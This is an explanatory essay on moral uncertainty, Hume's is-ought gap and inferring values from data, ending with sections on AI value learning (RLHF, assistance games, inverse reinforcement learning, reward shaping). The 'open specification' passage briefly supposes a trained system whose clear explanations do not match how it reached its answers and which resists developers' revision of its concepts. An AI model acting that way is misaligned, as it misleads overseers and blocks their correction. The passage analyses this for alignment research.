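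It is also unclear what a credence of 0.7 in a norm could be on Gibbard's own view. Gibbard is an expressivist, who holds that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as a plan, and doesn't describe anything. Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* discusses Ava, who believes that eating meat is wrong but admits she might be mistaken. Her doubt can't just be weak disapproval. As Michael Smith pointed out, someone can be almost sure that eating meat is slightly wrong, or only half sure that it is very wrong, and a single degree of disapproval can't represent both how sure they are and how wrong they think it is.

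Beddor therefore uses two quantities: how firmly Ava plans to blame people who eat meat and how severe the blame would be. On one version, the firmness of a plan is the proportion of relevant situations in which she would show the dispositions that make up the plan, and there is an argument that a rational person's plans would then obey the laws of probability. The account implies that nobody can fully plan to blame meat-eaters while doubting that eating meat is wrong. Beddor finds it unclear whether that combination makes sense, though people who blame others out of habit seem to be examples.

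### Expected choiceworthiness

Gamblers consider both how likely a loss is and how large it would be. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose doing the same with moral theories. Each theory T assigns each option a choiceworthiness CW, a number for how strongly the theory favours the option. The expected choiceworthiness of option A is

P(T₁) × CW₁(A) + P(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

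and a person who is unsure which theory is true ought to choose an option for which this sum is highest.

Suppose a resident asks the home's cook for roast chicken. The cook has credence 0.9 in a theory on which eating animals is fine and refusing a reasonable request is a minor wrong. She has credence 0.1 in a theory on which cooking the chicken is a serious wrong.

| | Eating animals is fine (0.9) | Eating animals is seriously wrong (0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness |
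|---|---|---|---|
| Cook the chicken | 0 | −50 | −5 |
| Refuse | −1 | 0 | −0.9 |

By this rule she ought to refuse, although she is 90% sure that refusing is wrong. Under a rival rule, My Favourite Theory, she ought to follow the theory she thinks most probable, so she ought to cook the chicken. Under My Favourite Option, she ought to do whatever is most likely to be right, which here is also to cook the chicken. MacAskill and Ord argue against both rival rules in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* (2020).

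Johnson King (2022), in *Who's Afraid of Normative Externalism?*, describes a hard case for My Favourite Theory. Suppose someone has credence 0.5000001 in a theory that slightly prefers an act to a safe alternative, and 0.4999999 in a theory on which the act would be a moral disaster. My Favourite Theory still recommends the act, though most people would think it far too risky.

### Comparing one theory with another

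The cook's answer depends on the −50. Choiceworthiness, like utility, has an arbitrary unit, so we could divide all the numbers in the second theory by ten without changing what the theory implies. Cooking the chicken would then have an expected choiceworthiness of −0.5, and she ought to cook it. The recommendation changes when the −50 is raised to −9. To defend −50, the cook has to claim that cooking a chicken on one theory is fifty times as bad as refusing a request on the other, and neither theory includes such a comparison.

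If the two theories agreed about something else, such as how bad it is to break a promise, she could measure both wrongs against that. For theories without a common unit, MacAskill and colleagues discuss variance voting, which rescales each theory so that its values are equally spread out before taking the average. If we measure the spread over the cook's two options only, the gap between them becomes the same under each theory, say 1. Cooking then scores −0.1 and refusing −0.9, so the method favors cooking, as the more probable theory does. But the rescaling removes the reason for refusing, which was that much more is at stake under one theory than under the other. Measuring the spread over more options might restore that difference, but someone would have to decide which options to include.

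Some theories only rank options, so they provide no amounts to average. MacAskill and colleagues treat choosing between such theories as similar to combining voters' rankings of candidates. Theories with extreme stakes can dominate the sum, a problem known as fanaticism. If the cook has a one-in-a-million credence in a theory that gives cooking a chicken a value of −10 million, that theory contributes −10 to the sum, more than the other two combined. A theory on which the act is infinitely wrong would determine the choice at any credence above zero.

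### Unsure how to be unsure

The cook may also be unsure which rule to follow. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in My Favourite Theory and 0.4 in maximising expected choiceworthiness. She could average over the two rules, as she did over the two moral theories. My Favourite Theory gives cooking the chicken 0 and refusing −1, while the other rule gives them −5 and −0.9. Cooking then averages 0.4 × −5 = −2, and refusing averages 0.6 × −1 + 0.4 × −0.9 = −0.96, so she ought to refuse. But averaging is one of the two rules she is unsure about. If she instead follows the rule she finds more probable, which is My Favourite Theory, she ought to cook.

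She now needs a rule for choosing between these two answers, and she may be unsure of that rule too. The regress has no natural end. Sometimes the rules agree at some level and further doubts make no practical difference, but in this case she has to act on a rule she hasn't weighed against its rivals. A similar regress arises for rules of learning from data. A learner could treat every level as open to correction but would still need some rule for making each correction.

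### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson think the cook's calculation is a mistake from the start. In *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, Harman (2015) considers someone, B, who is 90% sure that an act is required and that omitting it would be a minor wrong, but who thinks there is a 10% chance that the act is deeply wrong. Harman holds that if the act is in fact required, B ought to do it and B's uncertainty makes no difference, even though it is natural to say that B ought not to take the risk. Weatherson uses the term "normative externalism" for the general view that the true moral norms apply to people whatever they believe about those norms.

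Externalists can still accept that factual uncertainty matters, as it does in the miners' puzzle. Harman treats moral uncertainty differently because, if a person's moral beliefs helped to determine what she ought to do, holding a false moral view would excuse her. Suppose one care worker gives a resident a biscuit containing nuts, with no way of knowing that he is allergic. Another ignores a resident she knows is in pain, because she is certain that the pain of old people doesn't matter. Most people would excuse the first worker but not the second. Yet expected choiceworthiness, calculated from the second worker's own credences, implies that she did nothing she ought not to have done.

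In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli (2017) replies that the probabilities should be epistemic, which on a natural reading means that they measure how well a person's evidence supports a moral view, not how sure she is of it. The worker who ignores pain has no good evidence for her view, so her certainty doesn't help her. This answers the example, but the same problem arises for someone whose upbringing gave her misleading evidence. It is much less clear whether such a person is to blame, so the objection is weaker against Sepielli than against the original proposal.

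Defenders of expected choiceworthiness also complain that "do what is actually right" gives the cook no guidance, since she doesn't know what is right. The complaint has some force, but the regress limits it, because a cook who doubts that she ought to maximise expected choiceworthiness gets no guidance from that rule either. Defenders add that it is reckless to do something with a 10% chance of being a grave wrong. Weatherson accepts this consequence of his view but denies that moral recklessness is wrong.

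Both sides could be right about different senses of "ought", one that depends on the moral truth and one that depends on a person's evidence. The cook would still want to know which sense she should follow in deciding whether to cook the chicken.

Johnson King shows that being unsure whether externalism is true causes less trouble than one might expect. Externalism values each option by the true moral theory, and the cook doesn't know which theory that is, so she can't enter externalism in a table of rules as a single view. Johnson King therefore splits it into "externalism, and eating animals is fine" and "externalism, and eating animals is seriously wrong". If the cook divides her credence in externalism nine to one between them, their weighted average is −5 for cooking the chicken and −0.9 for refusing. The rule of expected choiceworthiness gives the same values, so she can move credence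 between externalism and that rule without changing the result. An externalist would answer that the cook still had no reason to make this calculation.

### Can a belief do the work of a desire?

If the cook concludes that it would be good to refuse, she still has to be moved to refuse, and followers of Hume deny that a belief can move her without a desire. Lewis (1988), in *Desire as belief*, defends Hume with an example about a philosophy department that must hire either Neiss or Meane. You like Neiss and can't stand Meane, but you vote for Meane, who is slightly better at philosophy, because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. Your belief seems to have overridden your desire, but Lewis answers that you also had a desire to hire the best candidate, even though it was "cold" and gave you no pleasure.

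An opponent could say that this cold desire is just the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis put the suggestion as an equation. Let C(A) be a person's credence in A, and V(A) how much she desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Å, pronounced "A-halo", be the proposition that A would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that for every A,

V(A) = C(Å)

and that this remains true when the person's credences change. Lewis argued that the equation contradicts ordinary decision theory. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give a simple version of the argument, in which C(Å | A) is the person's credence in Å given A:

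1. Before she learns whether A is true, V(A) = C(Å).
2. If she learns that A is true, her credence in Å becomes C(Å | A), so her desire for A becomes C(Å | A) too.
3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much she desires A.
4. So C(Å | A) = C(Å), which means that A and Å are independent.
5. But even if A and Å are independent now, she can learn something that makes them dependent.

Step 3 follows from decision theory's usual definition of desirability. The desirability of A is the average value of the ways A could be true, each weighted by its probability given A. Learning A does not change those probabilities.

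For an example of step 5, let A be "the home opens its garden in the evenings". The newcomer starts with these credences:

| | Opening it would be good | Opening it would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The garden opens | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The garden stays shut | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her credence that opening the garden would be good is 0.6, and it is also 0.6 given that the garden opens. A colleague whom she trusts completely then tells her, "If they open it, it won't be a good thing." She rules out the top left cell and divides the others by 0.7. Her credence that opening the garden would be good is now 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, but given that the garden opens it is 0. So by the equation, she desires the opening to degree 0.43 now, but her desire would drop to 0 as soon as she learned that the garden was opening, which contradicts step 3.

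Loosening the equation doesn't help much. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the two sides can differ greatly, so the argument also works against claims that desire is nearly equal, or proportional, to belief in goodness.

### Ways out

Hájek and Pettit challenged the assumption that Å is the same proposition for everyone at all times. Suppose that when someone calls a thing good, she means that it meets her own standards. Then the content of "opening the garden would be good" can change whenever her attitudes change, in just the way needed to keep the equation true. "Right" could work similarly, if the right act for a person is the one that maximises expected goodness by her own credences.

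Lewis anticipated this escape and thought it was too easy. It gives up a fixed meaning for "good", and with it the usual account of disagreement. If the newcomer says opening the garden would be good and her colleague says it wouldn't, both may be truly reporting their own standards. Hájek and Pettit reply that people can still have something to argue about if they assume their minds work alike, because a difference in attitudes would then suggest that one of them has made a mistake. But that doesn't help when a whole group's standards get worse together. And if "good" means "meets my standards", the newcomer's belief that something is good is a descriptive belief about herself.

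Bradley and List keep the meaning of "good" fixed and apply the equation only where A is purely factual and Å purely evaluative. They treat a possible world as a pair of a non-evaluative state and an evaluative state, much like Gibbard's pairs, and multiply the probabilities of the two states, as the newcomer did for Mr Hall. Learning a further fact then never makes A and Å dependent. The colleague's remark about the garden made them dependent because it was partly factual and partly evaluative, and the restriction excludes such remarks.

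The restriction excludes a lot, because people constantly learn from remarks like the colleague's. Even the simple claim that it would be good for Mr Hall to go first isn't purely evaluative, since its truth depends on whether standing hurts him.

Bradley and List offer a second way out, which allows facts and values to be correlated and gives up step 3. They imagine people who are poor sprinters but good high-jumpers, and who hope that athletic merit depends more on jumping. If these people learned that they would run well after all, they might hope that it depends more on sprinting. Desires plausibly change like this sometimes. In the garden example, however, giving up step 3 means accepting that the newcomer moderately wants the garden to open while knowing that it won't be good if it does.

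A third suggestion is to change the decision theory. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) prove a stronger version of Lewis's result, but argue that it may not apply in some versions of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than what it is evidence for.

### Storing values as beliefs

Lewis's argument allows a learner to keep all its opinions about value as beliefs, each with a probability, but it shows that the learner can't in general use the probability that A is good as the strength of its desire for A. After the colleague's remark, that probability is 0.43, but the sensible number to act on is 0, because the choice should depend on how good things will be if the garden opens. The probability also leaves out how good or bad an option would be. The cook has to distinguish a 10% chance of a grave wrong from a 10%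 chance of a trivial one, so a learner in her position needs to store degrees of value as well as probabilities.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, and that this is consistent with decision theory. If the learner calculates expected goodness on the assumption that A happens, it gets the correct value for the garden, which is 0. This formula seems the best for the purpose, but it may not be entirely safe. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the formula can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

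Broome thinks Humeans should accept the formula too. A Humean can say that a learner which always acts on expected goodness has one permanent desire, to bring about what is good, and that its beliefs only determine what it aims at. Whether or not one calls this a desire, something has to turn the beliefs into action. If a care robot's programming selected actions by some measure other than its beliefs about goodness, even perfecting those beliefs would not change what it did.

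The learner must also either keep its beliefs about facts and values independent or let them affect each other. Independence preserves Lewis's equation in the cases that Bradley and List allow. But then no purely factual discovery can change the learner's view of what is good, not even learning that everyone it trusts disagrees.

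## Whether facts can support conclusions about what ought to be

A care worker may learn that everyone she trusts disagrees with her about who ought to go first at the snack trolley. Whether this should change her mind depends on whether facts can ever support a norm. David Hume gave the best-known reason to doubt that they can. In 1739 he complained that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs and then switch, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be. He could not see how to deduce an "ought" from premises that contain none. Philosophers call the resulting thesis, that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, Hume's law. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are true.

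### Prior's dilemma

In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior argued that Hume's law, taken literally, is false. Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, presents Prior's case as two arguments.

Argument A:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Argument B:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
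- Either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid, so Hume's law fails whether the "either–or" sentence is normative or descriptive. If it is normative, argument A leads from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion. If it is descriptive, argument B does so, because both its premises are then descriptive.

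Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Implication*, classified the mixed sentence as neither normative nor descriptive. But the sentence is equivalent to "if tea-drinking is not common in England, all New Zealanders ought to be shot", which is the kind of normative premise that Hume's law requires people to add before drawing a normative conclusion. Humberstone (2024), in *A Farewell to Fragility*, reports that Russell gave up the three-way division for this reason.

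Another response starts from the fact that A and B can't both have true premises. In 1988 Toomas Karmo proposed that a sentence can be ethical in one possible world and not in another. The mixed sentence is ethical where tea-drinking is rare, because its truth then depends on the correct moral standards, but not where tea-drinking is common, because it is then true whatever those standards are. On this account, no valid argument with true, non-ethical premises has an ethical conclusion. Russell objects that whether a sentence is normative should depend on its meaning, not on facts such as how common tea-drinking is.

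### Russell's theorem

*How to Prove Hume's Law* (Russell, 2021) uses a simple version of the possible-worlds models of standard deontic logic, in which "it ought to be that p" is true if p holds in all the ideal worlds. A sentence is normative if changing only which worlds are ideal can turn it from true to false, and descriptive otherwise. This test does not depend on a sentence's vocabulary. "Either staff ought to knock or it is not the case that they ought to" contains "ought" twice but is descriptive, because it is true whichever worlds are ideal.

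Russell applies the same test to a whole set of premises, and proves a limited form of Hume's law:

Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion stays true however we change which worlds count as ideal.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose the "unless" clause does not apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true, and changing only its ideal worlds produces a second model in which the conclusion is false.
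2. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true in the second model.
3. The second model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

Suppose residents with walking frames always go first, and also go first in every ideal world. If we then count as ideal only worlds in which people go in order of arrival, the residents behave just as before, but it is no longer true that those with frames ought to go first.

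Prior's mixed sentence counts as normative because its truth depends on which worlds are ideal when tea-drinking is rare. Argument A falls under the "unless" clause because, if tea-drinking is common, changing which worlds are ideal cannot make the mixed sentence false. Argument B is not an exception to the law, because its premises include the mixed sentence and are normative when taken together.

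George Mavrodes raised a different difficulty in 1964. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". By this principle, if Mr Hall can't stand in a queue, it is not the case that he ought to, so a normative conclusion follows from a descriptive premise. In Russell's models, however, every ideal world is a possible world. If there is no possible world in which Mr Hall stands in a queue, he doesn't do so in any ideal world, whichever worlds are ideal. So this argument also falls under the "unless" clause.

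Facts alone can therefore establish a normative sentence only if that sentence would hold whichever norms were correct. Such sentences can be useful, as Mr Hall's case shows, but they can't help a learner decide which norms are correct.

Learning from what people say might seem to be a way round this. Humberstone repeats an example that Karmo credited to a student:

- Everything Alfie says is true.
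- Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere.
- So everyone ought to be sincere.

Both premises sound descriptive, but by Russell's test "everything Alfie says is true" is normative. If we change the ideal worlds so that sincerity is no longer required, what Alfie said becomes false, and so does that premise. A newcomer who believes whatever her manager says about how staff ought to behave has likewise accepted a normative premise. *Is/Ought Fallacy* (2018) describes philosophers who think the real problem is justification, not logic, because even a valid argument can't justify a moral belief if nobody has good reason to believe its premises.

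### Objections to the theorem

Humberstone argues that Russell changed the subject by judging premises as a set, because Prior was asking about individual premises. This objection doesn't seem very serious, because if changing the ideal worlds can't make any single premise false, it can't make the set false either. The theorem therefore still covers every argument whose premises are all descriptive. The "unless" clause is a more important concession. Argument A has a descriptive premise and a normative conclusion, so Prior was right about the unrestricted law.

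Humberstone also worries that the "unless" clause could become a "gaping hole". The same method yields a theorem that "everything is red" does not entail "something is red", unless the conclusion survives certain changes to the model. The conclusion does survive them, so this obvious inference falls under the exception, and the supposed barrier blocks nothing of interest. A theorem of this form is therefore useful only to the extent that its exceptions are harmless. The exceptions for norms seem harmless enough, since the conclusions they allow hold whichever worlds are chosen as ideal.

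Pigden has long defended a rival to Russell's explanation of Hume's law. On this view, if a moral term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, the argument stays valid whatever replaces that term. For example, "tea-drinking is common in England" equally entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Hume's law would then be no more special than the law that conclusions about hedgehogs need premises about hedgehogs. The weakness, which Pigden acknowledges, is that the rule exempts logical words, so Pigden has to deny that "ought" is one. Russell replies that the ordinary idea of entailment is broader and surely includes the step from "it ought to be that p" to "it is permitted that p".

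*How to Prove Hume's Law*, a satirical blog post named after Russell's paper, makes the harsher charge that the theorem is true by definition, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried. Russell defined normative sentences as those that can change in truth value while the facts stay fixed, so the facts can't entail them. The post also objects that Russell never asks whether "X ought to be done" might just mean "X promotes goal G under conditions K", which people could check by observation.

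The charge is partly right. The proof does follow quickly from the definition, though Russell thinks an intuitive principle ought to have an accessible proof. The definition also sorts Prior's mixed sentences without a list of moral words and explains why the exceptions exist. But the theorem can't refute someone who thinks that "ought" is about promoting a goal. They would say that which worlds are ideal can't change while all the facts stay fixed, because the facts determine which worlds promote the goal. Pigden makes a related point about the common view that moral facts can't vary independently of other facts. Even if some fact about pain necessarily makes an act wrong, the conditional "if it causes such pain, it is wrong" is not a truth of logic. So Hume's law could hold even if every moral truth depended on facts about the natural world.

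### What induction has that moral inference lacks

Hume's law is one of several similar barriers to inference. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1918, in a remark quoted by Restall and Gillian Russell, that no one can reach a general proposition from particular ones alone. Gillian Russell's theorem covers this case too, if we add new things to the model instead of changing the ideal worlds. Pigden gives the example of the Cambridge spies, a group of Britons who spied for the Soviet Union. In a model that contains only Burgess and Maclean, who both fled to Russia, "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true. Adding Blunt, who stayed in Britain, makes that statement false, but it remains true that Burgess and Maclean fled, however many other spies we add. For a similar reason, statements about the past don't entail statements about the future.

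General statements can be true or false, and observations can support them, even though observations of particular cases don't entail them. Similarly, as Pigden points out, Hume's law is no evidence that moral statements lack truth values. It also doesn't show that facts can't support norms, because entailment is much stricter than support.

Suppose the newcomer gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that every resident with a frame goes first, and 0.8 to the alternative that each does so with probability 0.5, independently of the others. After she sees three residents with frames go first, the probability of the general hypothesis rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), or about 0.67. The observations support the general hypothesis because it entails them, whereas they have a probability of only 0.125 under the alternative. A single resident with a frame at the back of the queue would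 refute it.

"Residents with frames ought to go first" entails nothing about who will go first, and it doesn't entail that anyone will object if those residents don't. If "ought" implies "can", it entails that they are able to go first, but nearly every rival rule also requires only what is possible. So the newcomer's observations are equally likely whether or not the norm is correct, unless she already assumes some connection between what she observes and whether the norm is correct.

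Induction also needs assumptions, as the grue emeralds and the no-free-lunch theorems show. But once the newcomer assumes something about how cases resemble one another, she can make predictions that may turn out false, whatever anyone wants. An assumption that links facts to norms gives her further opinions about what ought to be done, which she can compare with her other moral opinions but can't test by watching the queue.

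### How a bridge lets facts count

A bridge principle is a premise that links facts to norms. It need not be certain. Let F be "standing in the queue hurts residents with frames" and N be "residents with frames ought to go first". The table shows the credences of two people who start with the same credence in F and the same credence in N.

| | Independent priors | With a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| P(F) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
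| P(N) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P(N given F) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| P(N given not-F) | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The person with independent priors stays at 0.6 whether or not a doctor finds that standing hurts. The other person rises to 0.9 if the doctor confirms that it hurts and falls to 0.3 if the doctor finds that it doesn't.

The doctor did not supply the 0.9 and 0.3. A colleague who thinks that residents in pain ought to get their snacks in their rooms might reverse the two numbers. The same diagnosis would then lower her credence in N from 0.6 to 0.3, and both people would be coherent.

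A learner can also be unsure about the bridge. Suppose she has credence 0.7 that the bridge in the table is right and 0.3 that pain has no bearing on N, in which case her credence in N would be 0.6. Suppose she also thinks F is equally likely whether or not the bridge is right. When she learns F, her credence in N becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. Her credence in the bridge stays at 0.7, because learning F gives her no evidence about whether pain matters.

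She can test a bridge against her judgements about particular cases. If she assumes that staff ought to do whatever most reduces pain, it may follow that they ought to sedate residents secretly before the snack round. If she is surer that this would be wrong than she is of the principle, she has a reason to revise the principle. Goodman described this mutual adjustment for rules of inference. It counts as evidence only if her judgements about cases have some tendency to be correct, and that assumption is another bridge.

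### Which bridge?

Philosophers who disagree about the nature of morality accept different bridges, so they also disagree about what a learner should observe and what would show that she was wrong. The table applies five views to the rule that residents with frames ought to go first.

| View | How facts bear on norms | Relevant data | What would count as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalism | What ought to be done is fixed by some natural property, such as well-being | Pain, falls and mood under different queueing rules | The rule leaves residents worse off |
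| Ideal reflection | A norm is correct if people would accept it when informed and thinking clearly | How residents' views change as they learn the facts and hear each other's reasons | Informed, reflective residents would reject the rule |
| Social convention | People ought to follow the rules their group accepts | Rebukes, apologies and surveys | The group has no such rule |
| Intuition as evidence | A careful judgement that something is wrong is some evidence that it is | Judgements about many cases, made by different people | The judgement is false, even if everyone shares it |
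| Expressivism | Moral judgements express attitudes, so no factual bridge is needed | Whatever a person's own attitudes make relevant | The person would drop the attitude if she improved by her own standards |

Naturalism makes moral learning look most like science. G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that someone can grant that a rule reduces pain and still sensibly ask whether one ought to follow it. Many naturalists answer that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, although it was. This shows that the question can be open even if naturalism is true, but it is less help to a learner. Chemists could find out what water was by experiments that didn't presuppose the result, but if one naturalist cares about pain and another about residents' freedom of choice, measuring pain won't show which property matters. The goal-based reading avoids this problem by letting the goal vary. "You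 ought to let them go first if you want fewer falls" is an ordinary empirical claim, but a worker who doesn't care about falls can ignore it.

Views based on ideal reflection explain how a whole community can be wrong. Roderick Firth, for example, argued in 1952 that right acts are those that an ideal observer, who is fully informed and impartial, would approve of. A researcher can't consult such an observer, but she can inform real residents, let them argue, and see whether their opinions converge, which gives some evidence of what they would think after ideal reflection. However, she needs norms of good reasoning to decide which changes of mind are improvements. People might also keep disagreeing however long they reflected.

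If people ought to do whatever their group's rules require, a learner can use the same evidence as an anthropologist. But it also follows that a group's basic rules can't be wrong. In a home where nobody knocks before entering a bedroom and nobody minds, a worker who concluded that staff ought to knock would be mistaken, which seems implausible. Some relativists accept a more moderate version, where a group's deeper commitments, say to dignity, can count against its everyday rules. The group can then discover its own errors, but only those that conflict with something it already accepts.

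In 1977, Gilbert Harman challenged the use of moral intuitions as evidence. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", the best explanation of the observation includes a real proton. When someone sees children set fire to a cat and thinks "that's wrong", her upbringing and psychology seem to explain the thought whether or not it is true. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that people often do explain things by moral facts, as when they say Hitler did what he did because he was depraved. Harman could answer that a description of Hitler's motives explains as much without calling them depraved. The dispute matters to a learner because a judgement is evidence of a norm only if people are more likely to make it when it is true. Otherwise, collecting more judgements shows only what people think.

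Expressivists think it is a mistake to demand a bridge from facts to norms. On their view, someone who says that pain is a reason to let a resident go first is expressing a disposition to favour that resident on learning that he is in pain, not reporting a link between two kinds of fact that observations could confirm. This fits the way people argue, since a fact about Mr Hall's hip may be enough to change a colleague's mind. But it also means that facts persuade only people whose attitudes already make those facts relevant. Expressivists can still say that a stranger with different attitudes is wrong, but in saying so they express their own attitudes and offer no test that the stranger would have to accept.

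A machine could collect data relevant to several of these views at once by measuring pain, recording rebukes and asking people for their considered judgements. It may not matter much which view is right when the results agree, but when they disagree the machine needs a way to weigh the views, and more data of the same kinds won't provide one.

### Must learning values from human data fail?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's law to AI systems that learn values from people. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's rankings of its answers. Spizzirri combines the is–ought gap with two other problems: that human values may have no common measure, and that a powerful system may change the world its values were meant for. The conclusion is that fixed values alone are not enough to keep an advanced system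 aligned in new conditions, although Spizzirri grants that the present methods make models more helpful and less harmful. The part of the argument about Hume's law could also support a much stronger claim, that learning values from human data is bound to fail:

1. The data are descriptive, because they record what people chose, ranked, corrected or said.
2. Descriptive premises never entail normative conclusions.
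3. So the data underdetermine what ought to be done, and no amount of further data will help.
4. Building in a normative assumption only moves the gap.
5. So a system can't learn what ought to be done from human data.

Premise 1 is true in one sense. "You should knock" is a normative statement, but it is a fact about the manager that he or she said it. Spizzirri makes a similar point about Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers to fit written principles. The principles are normative, he argues, but the training only shows the model which answers count as complying. But a child's data are also descriptive in this sense, since she hears sentences and sees frowns. If descriptive data were enough to rule out moral learning, nobody could have learned anything about morality from other people.

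Apart from Russell's exceptions, premise 2 holds, but it is about entailment. A finite set of rankings also doesn't entail how people will rank the next pair of answers, yet models trained on rankings can often predict it. So the step to 3 needs another reason to think that data can't even support a normative conclusion.

Spizzirri's reason is that the same choice can express a moral commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system. But these are different facts about the person, and more data can often distinguish them. Suppose someone with a real commitment would choose the same option again next week with probability 0.95, and someone acting on a whim with probability 0.5. If she makes the same choice in three further weeks, the odds of commitment over whim rise by a factor of 1.9³, or nearly seven. When people choose imperfectly, their behaviour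 can reveal only so much about their goals, but this too is a limit on learning facts about people. Premise 3 is right about a different question, since even a complete account of someone's commitments doesn't settle whether she ought to have them.

A designer could build in a premise that links facts to what ought to be, such as that the system ought to do what people would want on reflection, and let the system use data to find out what that is. Assistance games, in which a system treats a person's utility function as unknown and estimates it through interaction, have a similar structure. If the premise is correct and the estimates are accurate, the system will reach correct conclusions about what it ought to do.

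Premise 4 is Spizzirri's rejoinder. Spizzirri calls the assumption that human values take the form of a utility function "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice", and thinks it is also false, because values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. But this treats two assumptions as one. The first, that people's preferences fit a utility function, is descriptive. It may well be false, but a designer can drop it and use a set of utility functions instead. Spizzirri answers that the system must still choose a single action, which brings back a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a request for human judgement. However, an arbitrary choice may be acceptable if two options are on a par and either is permissible. The second assumption, that the system ought to serve those preferences at all, is normative, and the system can't learn it from data about preferences.

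The gap does move, but the system doesn't necessarily fail. Every learner needs some assumptions that its data don't supply, even if it is only learning the colour of emeralds. The rejoinder shows that success depends on a premise that somebody has to choose. If the designer chooses badly, more data will make the system more confident in the wrong conclusions, though its predictions about people may remain excellent.

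Spizzirri partly accepts this when discussing moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If realism is true, the problem is to estimate those facts. Realism doesn't establish which moral theory is correct, or how to tell whether a system has found the facts and not just the biases in its data, but Spizzirri leaves open whether a system with fixed values could solve the estimation problem. Spizzirri treats constructivism, the view that moral truths are whatever a certain rational procedure would produce, in a similar way. A designer could build in the procedure instead of its results, but constructivists disagree about the procedure, and behavioural data can't be used to determine which of them is right.

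Spizzirri proposes an "open specification", a system that, through continued contact with people, keeps revising its values and the concepts it uses to express them. This wouldn't close the is–ought gap, as Spizzirri acknowledges, because later corrections are as descriptive as earlier ones. The better argument for it is that concepts can become inadequate. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system then becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. The developers would now want to distinguish clarity from accuracy, but a system that treated the original meaning as final would have no reason to let them.

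## Inferring values from behaviour

A designer can build a system on the premise that it ought to serve people's preferences, but the system still has to learn what those preferences are. Much of its evidence will come from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer a person's reward function from their policy.

Economists had been working on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One team of economists estimated what Danish car owners wanted under very high car taxes, then used the estimates to predict the effects of lower taxes, although Denmark had almost no history of them to learn from. Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, hills and scenery from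 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how accurate an inferred reward function has to be depends on its use. If a machine only has to copy an expert, a wrong reward function is acceptable as long as it produces the right behaviour, but a machine that will do things for a person that she can't do herself needs the right one.

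To infer values from behaviour, a learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards lead to conduct. The simplest is that people always choose the best action. A popular alternative, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return a person can expect if she takes a and acts as well as possible afterwards. She chooses at random when β is 0 and nearly always picks the best action when β is large.

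### Scale and shaping

Even when the behavioural model is right, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of them differ only in scale, which is arbitrary for rewards as it is for utilities. This ambiguity is harmless because a helper will act the same way whichever scale it uses.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and let s′ be the state that follows. Then define a new reward function:

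R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole course of events, these bonuses and losses cancel except for −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, which is the same whatever the agent does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out the converse: under a standard model of noisy choice, two reward functions over states and actions that predict the same behaviour differ only by shaping.

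Suppose a resident, Mrs Bell, can read in her room or take the lift to the dining room and eat. The discount factor is 0.9, and two reward functions are under consideration:

| | She wants the meal | She enjoys the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in her room | 1 | 1 |
| Taking the lift | 0 | 9 |
| Eating in the dining room | 10 | 0 |

Taking the lift is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first reward function and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the second. The second function is the first after shaping with a potential of 10 for the dining room and 0 elsewhere, so both predict the same behaviour. Suppose the dining room then moves, and the lift opens onto an empty landing. If she wanted the meal, she should now stay in her room and read. Under the second function the ride is still worth 9, so a helper that had learned that function would send her up and down in the lift.

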